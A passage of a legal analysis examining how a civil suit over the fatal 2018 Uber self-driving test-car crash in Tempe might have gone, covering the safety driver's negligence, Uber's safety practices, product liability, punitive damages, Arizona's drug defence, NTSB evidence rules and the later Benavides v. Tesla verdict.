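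Kratter and Morrison also questioned whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, which was the earliest a driver could be expected to notice Herzberg, and it needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. They calculated that this left 1.8 seconds to see her and react.

The subtraction understates the time Vasquez had to start braking, because a car covers less ground each second while braking than at full speed. At the braking rate the Tempe police calculated, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet. It was 243 feet away when it left the bend, so she had roughly 2.7 seconds.

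A jury could have held Uber liable for Vasquez's negligence, just as it could hold a delivery company liable for a driver distracted by a phone. The jury would not have had to decide whether Uber's software was defective, or even how to split the blame between Uber and Vasquez, since Uber would have had to pay both shares.

Uber might have encouraged this by admitting that it was legally responsible for its safety driver's conduct. In many states, once an employer admits such responsibility, judges dismiss separate claims about how it trained and supervised the worker, because those claims can't add to the compensatory damages. An Arizona judge who took that approach could have kept much of the evidence about Uber's safety culture from the jury, though judges often allow such evidence when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages.

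### Uber's own carelessness

To win a claim that Uber itself was negligent, the family would have had to prove that the company took less care than a reasonable company testing such a car would have taken, and that this lack of care contributed to Herzberg's death.

Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the companies had solved both by December 2018, nine months after the crash.

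Rule 407, the evidence rule that also covered Tempe's removal of the bricks, would have stopped the family from using this fix to prove negligence. But if Uber had argued at trial that the two systems could not run together, the family could have used the fix to disprove that.

Uber could hardly have called a jaywalker unforeseeable. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet its software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber's best answer was that unfinished software makes mistakes and that the operator was there to catch them. That is reasonable up to a point, but it makes how Uber chose and supervised its operators much more important.

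The family could have pointed out that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people in each car, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber maintained that the second person had handled data rather than safety and that cost had nothing to do with the switch to one. Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators in Tempe, told Wired that a solo operator would typically test only more mature software, and that his colleagues were "very uneasy". Two operators whom Uber had fired for taking photos at work told the magazine they would not have taken them with someone beside them.

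Uber did have a case. It had given Vasquez at least three weeks of training, banned phones, received no complaints about her and even paid her a bonus. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. But Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed video of her at work. If she habitually looked down as often as she did that night, a few random checks might have caught it.

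### A defective product

A product liability claim would have tested whether the software was defective, but it was the hardest of the ordinary claims to win. Strict liability generally applies to businesses that sell or supply a product, and Uber had not sold its driving system to anyone. It was testing a prototype in its own car and had stopped giving passengers free rides in its test cars in November 2017.

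The family could have argued that a company putting a machine on public roads should bear the same responsibility as one that sells it. A judge might well have rejected that argument before trial. If so, the family could still have argued that the design was negligent, but Herzberg's own carelessness would have reduced the damages.

Volvo was another possible defendant, since it had sold the car and allowed Uber to set it up so that Volvo's braking system switched off during self-driving. But Uber had decided to test that way, and Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system would probably have prevented the crash had it been on.

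### Punitive damages

Arizona courts award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with an "evil mind". In an accident case, this generally means the defendant knew of a substantial risk of serious harm and consciously disregarded it.

The best evidence that Uber had been warned about safety problems was an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck division, sent to executives and lawyers five days before the crash. According to Wired, he complained that some drivers in the car division seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day. He urged Uber to put a second operator back in each car and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

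An Uber technical program manager made broader accusations in a 48-minute phone call to the Tempe police. According to Kratter and Morrison, he said he had warned his superiors about inattentive operators two years before the crash, and that some operators had fallen asleep at work. He also said Uber had built an alert for operators who took their hands off the wheel, then removed it. At a trial, he would have had to repeat this under oath, and Uber's lawyers would have cross-examined him.

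Kratter and Morrison also quote an email that they attribute to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and date to the day after the crash: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." The email would have looked terrible to a jury, but because of its date it is weak evidence of what Uber knew before the crash.

Uber could have argued that it cared about safety because it had fired nine operators for breaking the phone rule and retrained nine more. It had also had only five days to act on Miller's warning. The family had enough evidence to make punitive damages a real threat, but a jury could easily have found Uber careless without finding that it had an evil mind.

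### Herzberg's share of the blame

Uber's strongest defence was Herzberg's own conduct. Arizona law required her to yield and prohibited crossing outside a marked crosswalk between neighbouring intersections with traffic signals. The NTSB concluded that she could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The video shows her looking towards the car only about a second before impact. Uber's lawyers could fairly have argued that a pedestrian can see a car's headlights at night much more easily than a driver can see the pedestrian.

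Darkness alone was a weaker excuse. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who was dressed like Herzberg and holding a bicycle, and saw the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would have done worse. But the NTSB's investigators found the road much easier to see at night than it looked in the video that had seemed to support Uber. And darkness was no excuse for the software, because radar and lidar work in the dark.

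A separate statute about drugs and alcohol was the bigger danger to the family's case. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-711. Affirmative defense; limitation*, a jury may find a defendant not liable at all if the defendant proves that the person who died was under the influence of alcohol or a drug and, because of that influence, was at least 50% responsible for the accident. The statute applies in "any civil action", so Uber could probably have used it even against a strict liability claim.

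Suppose the family's losses are $10 million and only Uber and Herzberg are to blame. If the jury puts 49% of the blame on Herzberg, Uber owes $5.1 million. If it puts 50% on her because of the drugs, it can decide whether Uber owes $5 million or nothing.

The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the statute in *Franklin v. Clemett* (Judge Norris, 2016). A drunk spectator at a hockey game had climbed over several rows of seats to confront other fans, who punched him. He sued them and lost. He argued that the statute violated the state constitution, which leaves the effect of a claimant's carelessness to the jury. The court disagreed because a jury "may" rule for the defendant under the statute but does not have to. It also held that "under the influence" means impaired even in the slightest degree.

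Uber could have asked for a separate jury instruction on this defence. In 2020, the same court ruled that the ordinary instructions on comparative fault do not cover it, according to *Helmreich, et al. v. AHC, et al*, a note by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

Herzberg's methamphetamine level would have made it fairly easy to prove that she was under the influence. Linking this to the crash would have been harder, because her daughter said the two of them had often crossed there, so Herzberg might have done the same sober. For the defence to succeed, the jury would also have had to put at least half the blame on her, even though an attentive operator probably had time to stop. The defence looks more likely to have failed than succeeded, but success could have left the family with nothing.

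### What the jury could have heard

Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)) bars NTSB reports from evidence, so the jury would not have heard the Board's conclusions about Uber's safety culture.

The bar applies to the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, but not to the factual reports that its investigators write. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* makes this distinction, and the NTSB does not object to the use of factual reports in court. One of them is the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, by a group of investigators under Ensar Becic, the "group chairman". The regulation specifically places group chairmen's factual reports outside the bar.

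The family could therefore have used investigators' evidence about how the car worked and what its computers recorded. To argue that Uber should have acted differently, they would have needed their own experts, who could not just adopt the NTSB's conclusions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

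The statute covers only civil suits for damages. In the criminal case, Vasquez's lawyers attached the NTSB's final report to their motion and quoted it at length.

### What came out without a civil trial

Kratter and Morrison argued that Uber paid the family to avoid discovery and keep proof of its culpability hidden. Avoiding discovery is a plausible motive, but the settlement did not keep most of the important facts secret. The police released their file, and the NTSB's public docket included detailed reports on the software and Uber's operations. Kratter and Morrison's motion then made the program manager's accusations public.

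A civil case could still have revealed more. The family's lawyers never questioned Khosrowshahi under oath about the email, or asked the executives who received Miller's warning what they did about it. Uber might have kept some of the discussion of Miller's email private, though, since he had also sent it to lawyers. The program manager said that Uber had switched to one operator without an approved safety assessment, and no executive had to respond to that claim in civil court. No jury divided the blame or put a figure on the family's losses.

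The criminal process did not resolve these questions either. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*. Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign.

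Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* quotes attorney Jim McPherson, who objected that Uber could experiment with "potentially deadly technology in public" while two vulnerable women suffered the consequences. But Polk's decision did not mean that Uber would have won a civil case, because a prosecutor needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while a family suing for ordinary damages only has to show that its case is more likely true than not.

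Maricopa County prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, an "undesignated" felony that a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour, and received three years of supervised probation (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). Because she pleaded guilty, no criminal jury weighed her conduct against Uber's either.

### The lost precedent

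Because this was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, a trial could have shown other self-driving companies, their insurers and injured people roughly what a claim was worth. It might also have tested how far a company can rely on a human to catch its software's mistakes.

A jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case. Precedent comes mainly from the written opinions of appeal courts, and only on the legal questions that someone appeals. If the family had won because Vasquez was careless, the court would have applied the old rule that employers are liable for their employees' carelessness. A useful ruling on whether a prototype counts as a product, or on how the drug defence applies to a self-driving car, could have taken years of appeals. When Uber settled, the public lost more information than precedent, and the relatives had no duty to risk their compensation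 to provide either.

*Benavides v. Tesla* gives some idea of what a trial can add. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver settled, but Tesla went to trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which therefore owed about $243 million in total.

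Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs in the case recovered it from the car's computer.

The comparison with Uber is imperfect because Tesla sold its car to the driver and did not employ him. Uber employed Vasquez, so if a jury had split the blame between the two in the same way, Uber would have had to pay both shares, less any reduction for Herzberg's own fault.

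The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas Herzberg's husband and daughter settled in ten days. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had already said it would appeal. The verdict does not bind any court in Arizona.
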